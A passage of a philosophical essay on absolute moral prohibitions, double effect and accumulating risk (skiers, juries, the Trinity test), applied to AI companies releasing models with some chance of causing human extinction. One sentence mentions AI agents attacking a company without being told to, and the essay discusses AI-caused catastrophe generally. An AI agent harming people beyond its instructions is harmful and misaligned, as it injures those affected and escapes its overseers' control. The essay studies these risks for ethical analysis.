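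Smith and Jackson add that you might be skilled enough to kill both men with a single bullet. The threshold view forbids this because it is one act with a 7.84% chance of killing someone innocent. Yet the view permits each shot if you fire twice, even though that would kill the same men and save the same twenty people.

Huemer turns the objection into a principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If each of two acts is all right whether or not you do the other, then it is all right to do both. He needs the words "whether or not" to exclude cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if you cut both. Cutting one wire is all right only if you leave the other alone. The skiers' case is different because shooting one man has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

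His main example is criminal justice. Anscombe held that one may never knowingly punish an innocent person. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a court convicts people only when the chance that they are innocent is one in 20,000, a thousandth of the limit. By the 1,026th conviction, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person is over 5%. After a million convictions, it is practically certain that it has. If the limit applies to the whole series of convictions, no large country could have criminal courts.

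One might answer that the limit applies to the total risk from all your actions. Shooting the first skier would then bring you so close to the limit that you must let the second go. But it is hard to believe that ten people must die because of what you did a minute earlier to save ten others. Huemer notes that on this view two juries could need different standards of proof for the same evidence. A jury with no history could convict at 95%, while a jury that had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of innocence would need 99%. If the total also included risks that other people have taken, every conviction anywhere would make the next one harder to justify, until no court could convict anyone.

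### Judging each victim separately

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson in 2008 that the prohibition on killing rests on the claims of particular people, as Tenenbaum describes in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017). Each skier has a claim against you, which can be overridden if you are "morally certain" that he is guilty. But nobody has a claim based on the combined 7.84% risk, because "one skier or the other" is not a third person. On this view, you may shoot both, and the courts may stay open as long as they treat each defendant carefully enough.

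This idea permits terrible acts if the risk is spread over enough people, although it is attractive when applied to trials. In Huemer's example, a soldier fighting a just war can end it either by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a harmless civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroying it with a nuclear missile, killing a million people. A rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk forbids shooting the brother but permits the missile, because each resident of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

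Someone who accepts double effect can object that the missile is a terror attack and therefore forbidden on other grounds. Tenenbaum's example avoids this objection because nobody in it wants to hurt anyone. He is about to drive to a shop for running shoes when officials tell him that his car will release a virus. At any moment exactly one person in the world is not immune to it, but the virus moves so fast that it is almost sure to find and kill somebody within the hour. Each of us has about a one in seven billion chance of being the victim, a smaller risk than drivers routinely impose on their passengers. Surely he may not buy the shoes. If the virus kills someone, that person will have a claim, and he knew there would be such a person.

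The reply does not help with extinction. Judging victims separately gives each person a low probability of death when a danger falls on one person out of many. Extinction kills everyone together, so a 4% chance of it is a 4% chance of death for each of us. A second act with the same risk endangers the same people again and raises each person's risk to 7.84%. Huemer noticed that judging victims separately does not resolve the paradox when two acts endanger the same person. He allowed that such cases might be rare enough not to worry about, but acts that risk extinction always endanger the same people.

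### Better thresholds

Tarsney thinks an absolutist can defend at least one threshold that isn't arbitrary. In his example, he has tickets to a game this afternoon, but he can't remember whether he promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than anything else he could do, and breaking one is worse than anything else. If he made no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

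For each level of value, Tarsney asks which option is more likely to reach at least that level, without multiplying the values by anything. If one option is at least as likely as the other to reach every level, and more likely to reach some, it *stochastically dominates* the other, and it is very hard to see how choosing the other could be reasonable. If the chance that the promise was made is exactly 50%, painting dominates. Painting is sure to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. The two are equally likely to be worth at least 20, but only painting can reach the higher value of keeping a promise. If the chance is 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only 49%. So in the simplest cases, one must not act if the chance of breaking the prohibition is one half or more. Tarsney mentions that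 Catholic moralists defended a similar rule called "probabiliorism".

As he says, this is only a minimum. No absolutist would let a judge sentence a man who had a 49% chance of being innocent, and absolutists are free to look for other reasons to be stricter. But the argument itself is of little use to them on extinction. It rules out a machine that is more likely than not to kill everyone, which they could reject without the argument.

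For the case of the skiers, Tarsney suggests judging each choice alone and never adding up the risks across choices. You may then shoot both men, even with a single bullet, because you are making two choices and carrying them out with one movement. But if you can't hit either man alone, and can only kill both or neither, you have one choice with a 7.84% risk, and killing them is forbidden. So you may kill two men with one bullet only if you could also have killed them one at a time. Tarsney calls this extremely counterintuitive, but accepts it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

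To show why, Tarsney builds a chain of small steps. Someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. A thousand people may each do this independently, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is then about 99.996%. If so, it seems that one person may do it a thousand times in her life, or a thousand times at once, or by pressing one button. It seems to follow that she may press the button when it is sure to kill exactly ten innocent people, and even when she knows their names. But then she is knowingly killing ten people to save ten thousand, and she is no longer an absolutist. To remain one, she has to reject one of the steps. Tarsney would reject the step that combines a thousand choices into a single choice.

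Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that absolutists face a problem if they hold that whether an act is forbidden depends only on that act and its risks, and never on the alternatives. He proves that they need a fixed limit on risk and will give different verdicts on the same risks taken singly and together. But an absolutist can compare her options instead. One rule he offers is to choose whatever does least wrong on average, and to consider the good an act would do only to break ties. This would allow her to launch the asteroid device if launching it was the less dangerous choice. But it would never allow her to shoot a skier, or do anything else with a slight risk of wrongdoing, when she could stay at home and do no wrong, so in practice it comes close to forbidding every avoidable risk.

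His other rule limits how much good can count when it competes with a wrong. For example, if killing an innocent person counts as −100 and the good done by an act that might kill can count for at most 60, a certain killing is always wrong, because 60 is less than 100. A 1% risk of killing counts as only −1, so a modest benefit can justify it. No benefit can justify a risk above 60%. This threshold follows from the limit, but the choice of 60 as the limit still needs a justification. Lee-Stronach argues for having a limit because the value of doing good depends partly on not wronging people to do it, an idea he finds in Kant.

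The accumulation problem doesn't quite go away either. Suppose two acts each carry a 40% risk, counted as an expected harm of 40, and each has a benefit worth 50. Either act is acceptable alone because its benefit exceeds its expected harm. Together, their expected harm is 80, but their benefits can't be worth more than 60. So the second act is wrong because of the first, much as it was for the juror who had used up her budget.

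An easier solution is to give up the claim that no amount of good can override the ban. Huemer recommends this, and Tarsney reports that the philosopher Seth Lazar takes a similar approach. If it takes a benefit of a thousand lives to justify killing an innocent person, then a 1% chance of killing one requires a benefit of ten lives. Two such risks require about twenty, so risks that are justified separately are also justified together. People who hold the secular version of double effect can reason this way about both intended and unintended harm, but an absolutist can't, because she would have to accept that a large enough benefit could justify murder.

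### Risk as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum believes the whole debate went wrong when philosophers began multiplying value by probability. That calculation makes sense for someone who wants to produce as much of something as possible, such as happiness or money. But people who refuse to lie out of respect for others aren't trying to produce as much respect as they can, so it is unclear what they would be calculating if they multiplied the wrongness of a lie by the chance of telling one.

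Tenenbaum suggests that rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and that risk changes which kind of act we are performing. Killing someone, endangering someone's life and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, each with its own rule. We may endanger a life only for something very important, but we may impose trivial risks for small benefits. The boundaries between these kinds are vague and don't follow the probabilities exactly. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that he might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing at him from ten metres. Yet firing at the man still counts as endangering him, and driving him home doesn't.

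In the skier case, he thinks you may shoot a skier if you know that the skier is a murderer, but not otherwise. This test doesn't use probabilities, so they can't add up across skiers. If there is a 4% chance that a skier is innocent, you probably don't know that the skier is a murderer, and you would have to let both groups die unless you could find out more.

But a similar problem arises when such acts are repeated. A soldier might know, each time he fires, that his target is an enemy fighter, and also know that over a long war he is bound to be wrong about one of them. Tenenbaum replies that a series of acts can itself be an act, with its own rule. In his best example, a man brings his dog to work, knowing that one of his colleagues, he doesn't know which, has a dangerous allergy. The colleague would be in danger only if the two of them got stuck in the lift together, which is very unlikely,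 so bringing the dog is fine. Then the man gets a new job operating the lift. Each trip is as safe as before, but sooner or later the lift will stick with the colleague in it. If that had happened in his old job, he could have said, "that was a tragic coincidence," but he can't say so in the new one.

This seems right, and it doesn't make anyone's permission depend on a lifetime budget, so he may still bring the dog in once in a while. But it leaves a lot to judgement. Lee-Stronach complains in his thesis that words like "reasonable" and "acceptable" either hide the probabilities and values that a decision depends on or simply repeat that the risk is permissible. The same complaint applies to "endangering". We all recognize it when someone fires a gun, but not all of us recognize it when a company releases software that might, by some route nobody has described in detail, end the human race.

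In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) also doubts that probability is what matters, and he proposes a specific alternative. In his example, someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man with a revolver picked at random from an enormous pile containing only one bullet. If the pile is big enough, the player is less likely to kill the man than to kill a neighbour by making toast, a risk Smith puts on the order of one in billions. Yet anyone may stop the player, by force if necessary, even though no one may stop a person from making toast.

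Smith's explanation is that the bullet has to be somewhere, so if the gun went off, nothing more would need explaining. But if the toaster killed the neighbour, we would want to know about the wiring, the gas and the missing smoke alarm. He therefore measures risk by how *abnormal* the harm would be, meaning how much explanation it would need beyond the act itself. In his 2025 paper, he suggests that we should use the same measure to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

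Abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. If a fatal fire would be a bizarre result of making toast today, and equally bizarre tomorrow, it seems no less bizarre as a result of doing both. So two acts that are permitted separately will also be permitted together. But this is a weakness when there are enough acts. If a billion people make toast every day for years, some of them will die, and a government that ignored this because each fire was abnormal would be making a mistake. Smith leaves room for limiting both kinds of risk at once, though a limit on probability would bring back the problem raised by the skiers.

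It is also hard to say how abnormal an AI catastrophe would be. Many things would probably have to go wrong before an AI killed eight billion people. But developers who admit that they can't reliably control their systems, and who have watched agents attack a company without being told to, could hardly call it abnormal if a stronger system did something worse.

### A ban on acting in order to kill

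Absolutists who rely on double effect forbid acting in order to kill an innocent person. Unlike the broader prohibition on killing considered so far, this one needs no threshold of probability, because whether someone is acting in order to kill doesn't depend on the odds. A man who tips poison into a reservoir, hoping it will reach his enemy's tap, is trying to kill him even if his chance of success is one in a million. A successionist who picks a machine because it has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is likewise trying to kill us all, so both of them break the prohibition.

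The healer doesn't, at one in a thousand or at one in ten. Her risk has to be weighed instead.

If the prohibition covers only attempts to kill, an absolutist can refuse exceptions for low probabilities without forbidding everyday acts. Huemer sees the appeal of this view. Forbidding every act that risks killing someone is absurd because every act carries some such risk, but most acts carry no risk of being attempted murders. A woman driving to work knows that she isn't trying to hit anyone, even if she doesn't know whether she will.

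It also stops risks from adding up to a violation. A driver who makes a thousand car journeys, none of them in order to kill anybody, has not attempted to kill. But a murderer can't escape the prohibition by dividing his crime into steps that are each harmless. If he puts a harmless trace of arsenic in his wife's tea each morning so that the traces will build up and kill her, he breaks the prohibition every morning.

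However, people are not always sure of their own intentions. Smith and Jackson, whom Tenenbaum quotes, used this against the proposal. A driver might have an unconscious wish to hit her brother-in-law, and if she may not take *any* chance of acting on a murderous intention, the old paralysis returns. Huemer thinks that she could limit the ban to conscious intentions. Tenenbaum gives a better answer, which is that the rule covers what we do intentionally, not our chances of breaking it. The driver complies if she isn't trying to kill anyone, whatever others might suspect about her unconscious wishes. This means that some people will break the prohibition without realizing it, like a founder who has persuaded himself that he wants only cures. That is uncomfortable, but most of us already believe that people can deceive themselves about why they do things.

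Martin Smith has a more troubling objection. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and he agrees to play roulette on his sleeping neighbour with a revolver from the enormous pile because a stranger offers him a slice of toast for doing it. He wants only the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill of it. Double effect can condemn him for having no proportionate reason, but then it has to explain why toast is a good enough reason to use a toaster that is at least as dangerous. The conditions on intention and means won't explain the difference, so an absolutist who relies on double effect has to say that proportion depends on more than the size of the risk and the size of the benefit. Perhaps it matters that he points a gun at a particular man who gets nothing out of the arrangement, while neighbours all accept the small dangers of each other's kitchens.

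In Smith's companion case, a man with a working toaster makes toast he doesn't want, solely because it puts his neighbour at a tiny risk of death. Smith thinks this is nasty but plausibly permissible, and that breaking the man's fingers, or even his toaster, to stop him would be an overreaction. If the man hopes his neighbour will die, double effect makes him a would-be murderer. An absolutist can accept that and still oppose breaking his toaster, because how much force we may use against someone depends largely on how dangerous he is, and this man is hardly dangerous. It doesn't follow that he is doing nothing wrong. Still, most people won't feel much horror at him, and they may start to wonder whether the prohibition is really about aims.

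### Doubt about innocence

The skiers remain a problem. You would clearly intend to kill each man you shot, but the prohibition covers only the innocent, and you don't know whether he is innocent.

An absolutist might limit the ban to people who intend to kill someone *innocent*, so that the victim's innocence has to be part of the intention. Huemer shows that this excuses the terror bomber. He can say, perhaps truthfully, that the innocence of the people in the city was no part of his reason for bombing them, since his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn him, the absolutist has to say that the ban also covers intentionally killing people when you have good reason to think they are innocent. She then has to say how good the reason must be, and whether a 4% chance of innocence is enough, so she faces the same choice between requiring certainty, prohibiting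 any risk and setting a threshold.

Some absolutists can avoid this problem. If Aquinas is right that a private person may not intend to kill even an attacker, then you may not shoot either skier, regardless of which is guilty. A pacifist who rejects all intentional killing can avoid it too. But Aquinas allowed soldiers and officers of the law to kill wrongdoers deliberately, and they can be mistaken about who the wrongdoers are. An absolutist who agrees with him needs something like Tenenbaum's rule that one must *know*, or must accept a threshold.

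Extinction is the easier case here, because the eight billion people alive include many babies, and nobody can seriously doubt that they are innocent. A successionist who aims at everyone's death aims at the deaths of people he knows to be innocent, so an absolutist can condemn him without settling what to do about the skiers.

If an absolutist prohibits only intended killing, her prohibition doesn't distinguish a healer with a 90% chance of killing everyone from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, since neither is trying to kill. She will surely think the 90% risk is wrong, and she can say so under the proportionality condition. But that condition involves weighing, which she wanted to avoid when the stakes were this high. She could add a second absolute ban, on any act with more than (say) a 5% chance of causing extinction, intended or not. But then she would hold a threshold view and would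 have to answer the usual questions about thresholds, beginning with why she chose 5%.

### Thirty-five releases

AI companies release one model after another, so accumulated risk matters more to them than to most people. Suppose each release independently has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of causing human extinction. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases | Chance of catastrophe by then |
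|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |

So a catastrophe becomes more likely than not after 35 releases. Five companies that each released a model every six months would reach that number in three and a half years.

The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that all the models share a training method, and the only risk is a 2% chance that this method has a fatal flaw, which would cause disaster at the first release. The next 34 releases would then add no risk, so the total would stay at 2%, and a long run of safe releases would be evidence of safety. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, and a flaw that did no harm in a weak system might be fatal in a strong one. In that case, later releases could each carry a risk of more than 2%.

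On these figures, a threshold of 5% per release permits all 35 releases. Tarsney would get the same result by judging each choice alone. A threshold of 5% for the whole series forbids the third release, but someone has to decide whose releases count toward the series. If each company has its own 5% limit, five companies can make two releases each, for a combined risk of 18.3%. If all companies share one limit, a careful newcomer could be barred from releasing anything because two other companies released first. Huemer thought it absurd that a risk a stranger took yesterday could forbid me from taking one today. This seems less absurd here, where the stranger and I are endangering the same eight billion people, but that doesn't explain why the newcomer should be the one to stop.

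Under double effect, the 35 releases don't add up to an attempt to kill everyone, provided that no company made any of them for that purpose. They are all judged by weighing their risks against their benefits. The proportionality condition doesn't specify whether to weigh each release separately or the whole series together, and the verdict may depend on that choice. At each release, a company can say that the risk is only 2% and the benefits are enormous, but after 35 such decisions the combined risk it has taken is over 50%.

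Past risks shouldn't be added to the risk of the next release. After twenty safe releases, the twenty-first carries a risk of 2%, not 35%, just as someone who has survived a round of Russian roulette faces only the risk of the next one, though playing the first was still foolish. But a company should count together the future risks it has already decided to take. Tenenbaum's lift operator can't defend each trip separately, because he has taken a job that consists of trips. A company that borrows money against the sales of its next ten models must likewise justify a combined risk of 18.3% before it releases the first, while a laboratory that releases a single model and then reconsiders has only 2% to justify.

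## Weighing a risk of extinction that is not intended

Someone who foresees a risk of extinction without intending it still needs a proportionate reason to take that risk, meaning a good important enough to justify accepting an unintended harm or risk.

"Proportion" had a narrower sense in Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, where a man's force is out of proportion if he uses more than he needs. *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness* (Cataldo 2022) treats this as a check on the man's intention, since excessive force is evidence that he meant to kill. The modern condition adds a comparison between the good and the harm. If a farmer can get rid of rats only with a poison that will also kill the child next door, he fails the modern condition even if he uses no more poison than he needs, because getting rid of rats is not worth a child's life.

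Some risks are easy to weigh. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* gives the example of selling a life-saving medicine to millions of people while foreseeing that a very small number will die of rare allergic reactions. Few of us would want the company to withdraw the medicine, though we would if it only cured hiccups. But a risk of extinction endangers everybody at once, which no medicine does, and it is much harder to say what good would be grave enough to justify that.

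### Five considerations

According to Cataldo, the manuals used to teach Catholic priests moral theology generally recognized five standards for judging how grave the reason must be: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. We can apply them to the healer, whose machine may cure diseases but has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone.

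Extinction could hardly be worse, which counts heavily against an agent who risks it without intending it. But extinction is also unlikely in her case, and a possible harm takes a less serious reason to justify than a certain one.

Whether the danger depends on her act is determined by what would happen if she refused. If nobody else would build the machine, the danger depends on her entirely. If a rival will switch on an identical machine next month whatever she does, her refusal delays the danger by only a month. Even then, switching hers on could add a second chance of disaster, and the rival may be hurrying because of her.

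Closeness concerns the steps between the act and the harm. *Double Think and Double Effect* discusses a man who sells shotguns to support his family, which raises the risk that someone will get hurt. Nobody gets hurt unless a buyer fires the gun, and the buyer is a responsible adult who could choose not to. The healer's machine may also have to do many things before it kills everyone, but there may be no other person in the chain who could refuse. So the distance between act and harm excuses the healer less than it excuses the seller.

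Finally, the healer has about as strong an obligation as anyone could have to make the machine safe, because she built it and decides whether it runs. A passer-by would have little obligation to do so.

Most of the considerations on this list count against her, but the list doesn't specify how much a low probability makes up for a terrible harm. Philosophers have proposed at least four ways to decide that, and these lead to different conclusions about her case.

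### Expected deaths

The most familiar method is to multiply the number of people who might die by the probability that they will. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one in a million chance of killing everyone comes to 8,200 expected deaths. Häggström rounds this to 8,000 and calls it "an awful lot of corpses" for a single technical product. The risk from the healer's machine is a thousand times greater, which comes to 8.2 million expected deaths.

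That number is enormous, but the benefits could be too. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose the machine would bring forward by one year cures that prevent half of those deaths. It would save 30 million lives, so on this method the healer should switch it on. But she has to multiply the benefits by their probability as well. If the cures have only a one in four chance of working, the machine would save 7.5 million lives on average, and she should leave it off.

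The same calculation is much less favorable to taking a 10% risk, the lower end of Amodei's estimate for a civilization-scale disaster. If that disaster were extinction, the expected deaths would be 820 million, and cures certain to save 30 million people a year would have to arrive more than 27 years sooner to offset them.

These calculations depend heavily on whether we count lives or years of life. A cure may give an eighty-year-old another five years, whereas extinction would take seventy or more from a newborn, so the machine looks worse if we count years. The method also adds up risks and benefits without considering who takes the risk and who gets the benefit.

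Häggström worries instead that multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses may not be a sound way to make decisions. He would ignore a chance of 10⁻³⁰ that a new AI model will end civilization. He points out that crossing the street probably has a greater chance of starting a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He wouldn't condemn a one in a million risk solely because of the 8,000 expected deaths, although he thinks the number deserves very serious weight. This caution seems reasonable, but it does little to defend the healer, because one in a thousand is not a strange or tiny probability. Surgeons and engineers deal with risks of that size all the time.

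### Fairness without a total

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reject this kind of sum. On their natural-law theory, life, knowledge and friendship are all basic goods, but they have no common unit, so an agent has no total to maximize. This is a bigger break with Catholic tradition than it looks. Porter (2022) observes that Grisez sometimes expressed untraditional views in traditional language and had reservations about double effect as the writers of the manuals understood it.

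These writers still think that an unintended harm can make an act wrong. They judge such an act mainly by whether it is fair, in the spirit of the Golden Rule. A person should not impose on others a side effect that she would not accept for herself or for people she loves.

The healer should ask whether she would let a stranger take a one-in-a-thousand risk with her own children's lives for cures that would mostly help other families. Everyone bears the same chance of death, but not everyone benefits equally. A man with cancer may gain decades, while a healthy child may gain nothing for fifty years and has the most to lose. If the healer is building the machine because her mother is ill, but would be horrified if a neighbour built it for his mother, she is being unfair.

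This explains something the arithmetic leaves out. But the healer might sincerely answer that she would accept the risk, since people agree to knee operations that are at least as dangerous. A bold healer would then pass a test that a timid one fails, even though their machines endanger everyone else equally. Boyle could reply that the healer has to imagine being her neighbours, with their fears as well as their circumstances. That helps, but some of her neighbours are bold and others timid, so she still has to decide whose attitude to go by.

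If the healer asks only whether each person's share of risk and benefit is fair, she will get the same answer for a machine that endangers ten people as for one that endangers everybody. Most of us think she needs a better reason to use the second machine. Someone who refuses to add lives together has to explain why she does without appealing to the larger number of deaths.

### One complaint at a time

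Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold roughly that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, they compare individuals' objections and don't add up small ones to outweigh a large one. On this view, a television company may not leave an injured technician in agony so that millions of viewers can finish watching a football match.

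In the healer's case, suppose Ana will die this year unless the machine cures her, which it has a 50% chance of doing. Ben is young and healthy, and the machine would do nothing for him. Ben can object to a 0.1% chance of death if the healer builds the machine, and Ana can object to losing a 50% chance of life if the healer doesn't. Ana's complaint is about five hundred times as strong as Ben's, so the healer may build it.

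But Ana could be the only sick person in the world. Billions of people would have the same complaint as Ben, yet they could not combine their complaints against hers. The healer would then be allowed to accept 8.2 million expected deaths to give one woman an even chance of survival, which is surely wrong.

If contractualists gave full weight to the complaint of anyone who actually dies, however unlikely the death was beforehand, they would have to forbid everyday activities that carry a tiny risk of death, such as making toast. A more moderate proposal is to weight the complaint by the chance that *somebody* will suffer the harm, rather than by the victim's own chance. In the allergy case, each buyer of the medicine has only a minute chance of dying, but it is nearly certain that one of them will, so the victim's complaint keeps almost all its strength. The proposal makes no difference in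 the healer's case, where either everyone dies or no one does, so the chance that somebody will die is the same as Ben's own chance, one in a thousand.

Contractualists could let the number of people affected count, but they would then need to explain when it counts, and the injured technician would be less safe.

### No benefit is enough

The word *proportionate* suggests that there is always some benefit large enough to justify a risk. A few people deny this for extinction. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that economic growth and cures are worth nothing if everybody dies. It also argues that accepting such risks for their benefits has no natural stopping point, because we'll have the same reason to accept another risk later, and so on until we are almost certainly extinct. The essay concludes that we have to draw a line now. On this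 view, the healer may not run her one-in-a-thousand risk, whatever she could cure.

The argument is incomplete, because accepting a risk once does not commit anyone to accepting equally large risks forever. If the healer took a risk of one in a thousand and halved it each time after that, the total risk would never exceed one in five hundred, however long she went on. One reader of the essay replied that success with AI might also end the series by making the world so secure that nobody needed to take such risks again, though that is a lot to hope for.

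The essay allows two exceptions. A project that increases one risk of extinction may go ahead if it convincingly reduces the overall risk, as with the device that might deflect an asteroid. It may also go ahead to prevent something worse than extinction, such as permanent worldwide tyranny. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relies partly on the first idea. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", because so many other things threaten to wipe us out and AI might save us from them.

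Whether that is a good reason depends on the other risks. If they came to 3%, and AI could cut them to 0.5% while adding 2% of its own, the total would fall to about 2.5%. If they came to only 0.1%, building AI would make extinction far more likely. Another reader of the LessWrong essay thought the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI was vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. Aaronson regards the limit as a matter of individual judgement, but under double effect the healer owes other people a better reason for endangering them than being comfortable with the odds.

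The view that no ordinary benefit can justify raising the risk of extinction also has a problem with ordinary losses. If no number of cures can justify raising the risk by one in a trillion, then presumably we should give up any number of cures to lower it by the same amount. We might have to close every hospital for a reduction too small to notice. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to ignore very small changes in risk and say how small they must be. But the reluctance to trade extinction against everything else seems to reflect something that a list of individual deaths leaves out.

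### What extinction adds to the deaths

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes *going extinct*, the process in which the last people die, from *being extinct*, the condition afterwards. Torres holds an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and the last generation died peacefully of old age, nothing bad would have happened.

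Others think there is a further loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With today's population, 99% means about 8.1 billion deaths and 82 million survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the less deadly war, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants, perhaps for a very long time.

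Counting future people greatly increases the expected loss from a risk of extinction. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, a one in a million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. The healer's one in a thousand risk means an expected loss of ten trillion, more than any cure for the living could make up for. At the present number of deaths per year, ten trillion deaths would take about 170,000 years. Häggström thinks there are good arguments for counting future people, but he has come to see it as an impractical detour, since we already have good reason not to want ourselves and our families killed.

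Some further losses don't depend on the number of people who would have lived. Torres describes the view that extinction would end projects that pass from one generation to another, such as working out a complete science of the universe. Another worry is that if we are alone in the universe, nobody would be left who can tell right from wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought this so serious that he proposed a new duty to act so that the effects of our actions don't destroy the future possibility of human life.

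The absolute prohibition central to double effect doesn't cover the people whom extinction would prevent from ever existing. It forbids intentionally killing innocent people, and someone who never exists is not killed. A successionist breaks the prohibition because he aims at the deaths of the people alive now, and he would break it even if they were going to be the last generation anyway.

The proportionality condition is more open. Mangan's version mentions an evil effect without saying that the evil must happen to somebody, so the end of science or of moral life could count. The healer would then need a graver reason than she would for 8.2 billion deaths that left others alive. The doctrine doesn't specify how much graver, and the four ways of weighing differ on this. A count of expected deaths can include future people by adding them to the total. Contractualists find this harder, because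 a person who never exists has no complaint. Torres quotes Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who concludes that on Scanlon's view extinction would not be wrong if it had no unwelcome effect on anyone now alive. Finnis and Boyle can't add future people up, though they could say that ending human life altogether is a different kind of loss.

Catholics have a special reason to be careful about treating a person who is never conceived as being as great a loss as a person who dies, since this would make every celibate priest responsible for a grave loss. Torres mentions that the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but thought a *universal* refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. These views are consistent if what matters is that humanity continues, not that it be as numerous as possible. The end of humanity can then count heavily in the weighing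 without Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people automatically outweighing every other consideration.

### The Trinity test

Before the Trinity test of July 1945, physicists who feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had to weigh an unintended risk of extinction. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) reproduces an interview with Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists. Bethe recalled that Edward Teller asked in Berkeley in 1942 what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a great deal of energy if they fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough, each reaction might set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the laboratory, called this a terrible possibility and took a train to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton.

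Bethe calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain why in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Burning can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it, but hot air gives off X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. In a secret report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates and found that the air always lost energy faster than the reactions produced it. Where they were uncertain, they made the more dangerous assumption. Even so, the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose, and they warned that much larger bombs could reach temperatures that existing ones could not.

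According to Wiescher and Langanke, the three men wrote the report the year after the test, although Häggström tells the story as though the physicists went ahead in spite of its closing call for more work. In July 1945 the theorists had Bethe's estimate and whatever other calculations they had finished, but no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Researchers at Oak Ridge made those measurements in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than the three men had assumed in the report.

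In an article republished after his death, Bethe (2020) also argued that nuclear reactions would be less frequent in the material around a bomb than in stars, where even the important reactions are extremely slow. The sun, for example, would take several million years to use up its carbon.

The best-known number in the story is probably unreliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine article about a conversation with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview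 took place, because many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe thought she had completely misunderstood Compton. When a radiation physicist repeated her figure in 1975, Bethe answered that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

If Compton did set the limit at three in a million, that meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive. Horgan's figure gives fewer than 800. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out taking any chance at all, which is inconsistent with a limit of three in a million. He may have meant any chance worth taking seriously.

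Whether Trinity was a case of foreseen extinction risk depends on the physicist. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain the air would not burn. He worried instead that the bomb might fail, because he had helped design the part that started the reaction. He foresaw no risk of extinction, so he had none to weigh. Compton had not seen the calculations, and Bethe thought the idea of the air burning still haunted Compton years later. If Compton believed there was a small chance of disaster when he let the work continue, he needed a proportionate reason, even though we now know there was no danger.

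Bethe was right, but physicists who are certain can be wrong. In 1942 he and his colleagues thought a bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and later found that this was very difficult. Although that mistake was harmless, it shows that anyone deciding whether to risk extinction has to allow for errors in the calculation as well as the danger it describes. AI developers are in a worse position because they have no equation comparable to the one for heat loss in air.

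The good that was meant to justify the risk also changed. The Americans had begun the project because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first, and by July 1945 Germany had surrendered. Physicists at Los Alamos had known for some time that this was coming and that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. Yet few of them questioned whether to go on, according to the CERN Courier, which names Joseph Rotblat as a notable exception. New reasons to continue included ending the war with Japan and letting President Truman know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin. But a risk that was proportionate to stopping Hitler may not have been proportionate to these goals, so anyone who believed in the risk should have weighed it again. Anscombe would have added that ending the war by killing the people of Hiroshima could not count as a reason, because a good that one plans to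 achieve through murder cannot justify a risk.

### Whether proportionality does all the work

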